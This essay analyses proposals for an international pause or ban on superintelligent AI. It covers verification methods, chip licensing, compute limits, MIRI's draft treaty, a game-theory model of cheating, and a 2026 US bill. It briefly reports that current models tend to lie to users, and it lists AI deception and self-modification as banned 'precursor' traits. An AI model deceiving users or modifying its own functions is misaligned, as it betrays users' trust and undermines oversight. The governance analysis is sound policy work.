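PauseAI takes its verification methods from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Five of the ten need no consent from the state under suspicion:

- satellite and infrared images of data centres
- whistleblowers
- monitoring of electricity use
- customs records
- records of large payments

Another three methods need the state's permission, because inspectors have to enter data centres, chip factories or the offices of AI developers. The last two, tracking a chip's location and having the chip report forbidden use, depend mainly on rules for the countries that manufacture chips. An importing state would not have to approve the design, though it might tamper with the chips after delivery.

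Each method has gaps. For example, a state can disguise a building or avoid customs checks by making its own chips. Wasil and colleagues expect a combination of methods to work better than any single one. They also acknowledge that inspectors in a data centre can probably detect a forbidden run only if the chips log their activity. This requirement makes the plan harder to carry out quickly, and without logs, even a state that admits inspectors may be unable to prove that it is complying.

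PauseAI is right that the large clusters leading companies use for their training runs are hard to hide, but a cluster for a run at the treaty's limit would be much easier to hide. One per cent of the chips in Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would be about 6,600 H100s. If each can do 10^15 FLOP a second and runs at 35% of that speed, together they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, and cooling and other equipment double the total, the cluster would draw about 13 megawatts. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Wasil and colleagues warn that rough measurements of electricity use may reveal only large violations, and a 13-megawatt load could easily belong to an ordinary business.

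### The chips already in use

PauseAI asks governments to list every company and data centre that has AI chips, call them, and later get them to install compliant firmware. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. That total includes retired chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so the number still in service is somewhat lower. More chips have shipped since then. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

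A moratorium would be easier to enforce because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so agreements with these five American companies would cover most of it. The rest is spread over many more owners and is equivalent to several million H100s.

Firmware is less uniform. Nvidia made only about half of the 20 million chips, and each of the other designers would have to write its own update. Petrie found public evidence of suitable security features only for chips of the H100's generation. Nvidia has said it shipped 4 million of those outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other chips may have the features too, but manufacturers publish little about this.

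Old chips matter less as new ones arrive. According to Epoch AI, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued and every new chip came with secure licensing, today's chips would make up about 15% of the total after two years, which would still be more than enough for a forbidden training run. The plan's production quotas would slow this replacement, so a government might do better to require secure chips first and restrict production later.

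Licensing would also affect many people who have nothing to do with the most advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest goes to uses such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller models, and a chip that counts clock cycles would stop for those uses too.

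### Smaller training runs and longer answers

Because algorithms keep improving, Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the FLOP limit whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. This is a reasonable way to keep the limit current, but the panel could act only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

Skeptics can also object that developers can now use computing power to get better results without more training, by letting a finished model work longer on each problem or by running many copies of it as agents. PauseAI acknowledges this on its page, citing OpenAI's o1, which reasons better because it spends more time thinking before it answers. A company could stop training and still get more capable systems from its existing models.

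Wasil and colleagues left detecting such use to later research. Petrie's licences would limit it, because they count everything a chip does, but a regulator could hardly withhold them without shutting down ordinary AI services. Hardware is also improving especially fast at running AI agents. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A rule that counts only training FLOP would not capture any of this growth.

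### Lessons from weapons treaties

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on two treaties to show that countries can control a dangerous technology that also has peaceful uses. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 191 states accepted limits on weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA uses inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images to check that states comply. It uncovered undeclared enrichment in Iran and found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s.

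The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, is the closer comparison. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have lawful industrial uses, as AI chips do, so Villasenor's contrast between scarce uranium and ordinary computing power does not apply to them. The convention's inspectors track these ingredients, and a member can demand a surprise inspection of another. Inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but they have also had to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, which suggests that declarations can be incomplete. Chips would be harder to track than large industrial plants, since factories make millions of them a year and they are easy to move.

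North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors had found the problem about a decade earlier, so the failure was in enforcement rather than verification. The authors concede that the nuclear regime has struggled with states like North Korea, and that the chemical weapons regime has similar trouble with powerful or uncooperative members, but they still think the nuclear treaty is the most successful model available. They also write that most other nuclear-armed states have complied or yielded to pressure, which is too generous, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

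Under offline licensing, if a country left a chip treaty, its imported chips would stop working within days or weeks unless its engineers could defeat the firmware. This is an advantage over nuclear inspections, since a country that leaves the nuclear treaty keeps its uranium. The threat of losing chips is much weaker against the countries that make them. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that none could issue one alone. But the manufacturer signs the firmware that checks the licence. If the United States left the chip treaty, it could order Nvidia to release a version without the check, and China could ask the same of Huawei.

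## The superintelligence ban and a draft treaty to carry it out

PauseAI mentions military intervention in half a sentence. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about it much more bluntly in TIME on 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold and keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

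Critics read this as a call to bomb data centres. Some read it as a call for nuclear war, because Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Defenders, including Yudkowsky, replied that the passage describes how states enforce any serious treaty, by announcing a limit in advance and using force only against those who cross it. The defenders are right that the article proposes force by governments and doesn't encourage private violence. But the countries best able to build a forbidden cluster have nuclear weapons, so critics can read the article correctly and still worry about escalation.

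### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed its 2023 letter with the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Tens of thousands of people signed. The 2023 letter had proposed a pause too short to build any institutions, and the statement avoided that problem by setting no end date. But it also set no threshold for how close a company could come to superintelligence, a kind of system that nobody had yet built.

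Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement did not say how anyone would implement a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander defended agreeing on a goal first and working out the details later, as is usual in politics. That is a fair defence of a petition, since someone can want a ban without having a view on FLOP limits, but a weaker defence of the policy, because some signatories might reject every version that inspectors could enforce.

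### The institute's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers published the fullest answer to Ball's objection the following month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes how the statement's prohibition could work in practice and includes a full treaty text. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The limits are low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and the researchers think setting them too high would do far more damage than setting them too low.

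Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips, and officials would track new ones from the factory. At first, inspectors with continuous physical access would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones, which members could keep using. Monitoring devices on the chips might later reduce the need for inspections and allow more kinds of use.

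The cluster limit is fairly well matched to the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at 35% of their peak speed would need almost six years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster is not much use for breaking the ban. It would, however, pass 10^22 FLOP, above which training needs approval, in three weeks. Many small clusters working together are a bigger problem. Forty of them, with chips worth about $20 million, could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two months if their owners could link them efficiently. Inspectors would have to notice that forty sites, each apparently legal, were training one model.

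### Banning research

Because better algorithms would undermine the chip limits, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Research on better ways to train one model across many small clusters would presumably fall under both bans. Governments would enforce the bans through national law and check that other countries were doing the same, using interviews with researchers and whistleblower reports, among other methods.

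This is probably the hardest part of the agreement to verify, for the same reasons that apply to PauseAI's proposed limits on publishing algorithms. The chip rules help a little, since someone eventually has to test a new training method, and a large test would need monitored chips. They also help a little with AI systems that do research themselves, but inspectors would still have to tell a model designing better algorithms from one writing ordinary software. Small experiments on unregistered chips would escape the inspectors.

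### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the US and China paused, the next country might need a couple of years. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that includes nearly every other state. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while export controls would deny outsiders AI chips and the means of making them. If a state defied the ban, the coalition would try diplomacy first, then sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the state's AI project directly, by force if necessary.

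The last step is the one Yudkowsky described in 2023, but with the US and China on the same side, which makes the threat much more believable against a third country. It is less clear what would happen if the US or China cheated, since neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. The agreement lets each check the other with its own intelligence services, so neither has to rely on a shared inspectorate to learn of a violation.

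The researchers accept that the agreement would make the US give up its lead, might expose secrets through inspections and would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not exist. In November 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. AI has advanced for another year since then, and states have not adopted the plan.

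### The version published with the book

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for a ban at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, calls its numbers guesses and says its drafters are not well versed in international law. It sets the same limits on training runs and clusters, and also limits post-training, meaning any training after a model's first long stage, to 10^23 FLOP. All further training of models that existed before the treaty would count as post-training, so companies could not keep improving today's models by training them more and more.

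The two proposals differ most in who makes decisions. The November agreement starts with an executive council of two members, the US and China, which can later admit others. The book's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, but they get one vote each, like the other members, and a simple majority can approve a surprise inspection. This removes their Security Council veto but makes the major powers less likely to join. A council of two is easier to imagine, though every other country would be accepting limits that the US and China could change between themselves.

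The draft would also give countries 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities. A country would have to report each training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, including the training code. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked, subject to appeal. In an emergency, its director could immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval. The agency would presume that any unauthorised run above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

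The treaty's members would consider countries that stayed out to have lost the right to own chips that could lead to superintelligence. The draft's annotations compare a non-member building even one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The draft includes a dispute process meant to minimize what it calls "Protective Actions."

### How long cooperation could last

A warning that a rival is cheating helps only if it arrives early enough to act on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop capability research but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. If the follower then cheats, it starts from the same level of AI as on the first day of the pause but with more chips, so it reaches the leader's frozen level sooner. If it cheats on the first day, catching up takes 12 months. This is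 longer than the six-month lag because the follower at first makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances, and it runs out of them as it catches up. After one year of the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months, and after two years it takes 5.7. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, the race resumes and the cheat gets 1.0. Let p be the chance of that. Complying is worth at least as much as cheating if

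2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

so p has to be at least 32%.

Inspectors discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m discoveries a month, so their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach 32%, mw must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intense monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This caps m at about 0.056, and at that rate the window must be at least 6.9 months long. In the example, it stays that long through month 18.9.

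| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

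Gan had no evidence for the values and chose them to illustrate the argument, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, but it depends on chips accumulating. PauseAI's production quotas would slow that accumulation, and in the model a complete stop to compute growth would keep the window at 12 months. Gathering chips in monitored sites should also help, because a real follower could cheat using only the chips it had hidden, whereas Gan's follower cheats with its whole research programme.

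The model's standard for deterrence is also much lower than the one MIRI needs. At the minimum level of monitoring, countries are deterred only because cheating offers no gain on average, and one that did cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Someone who thinks one superintelligence could kill everyone will want that chance to be far lower. Reducing it to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

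Gan also tested the threat to restart under the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than rejoin the race, and the follower knows it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So a government that takes the danger most seriously may find it hardest to threaten a race credibly. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by having the coalition stop the cheat's project, but if the cheat is a nuclear power, the objection to Yudkowsky's airstrikes applies again.

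### The Sanders bill

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently prohibit building or deploying a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also immediately pause work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

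The department would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

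*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who try to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause, according to a summary by Sanders and Casar, who compared this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Unlike the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute favoured in 2023, these penalties would apply to a forbidden training run even if it harmed nobody. Prison is also harder than a fine for an executive to treat as a business expense.

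The definitions would be harder to enforce. Investigators can count operations, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a system beats humans in most domains. The ban on precursors might cover products already on sale, since Scher and colleagues report that current models tend to lie to their users. The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who could prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed or shorten it by appointing people who quickly wrote lenient rules.

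The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

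Daniel Castro, president of the technology policy think tank ITIF (2026), called a ban on AI advances a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical, scientific and economic gains. Casar's response to such worries was that the bill would not pause all AI. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, asked for a "more measured approach".

The more serious objection for enforcement, which Casar said had come partly from the tech industry, is that the US should not impose a mandatory pause on itself without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, and the sponsors would use export controls to hold other countries back. But the American pause would begin first, and Trump, who would have to negotiate any agreement, told the UN that week that "whoever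 wins superintelligence wins".
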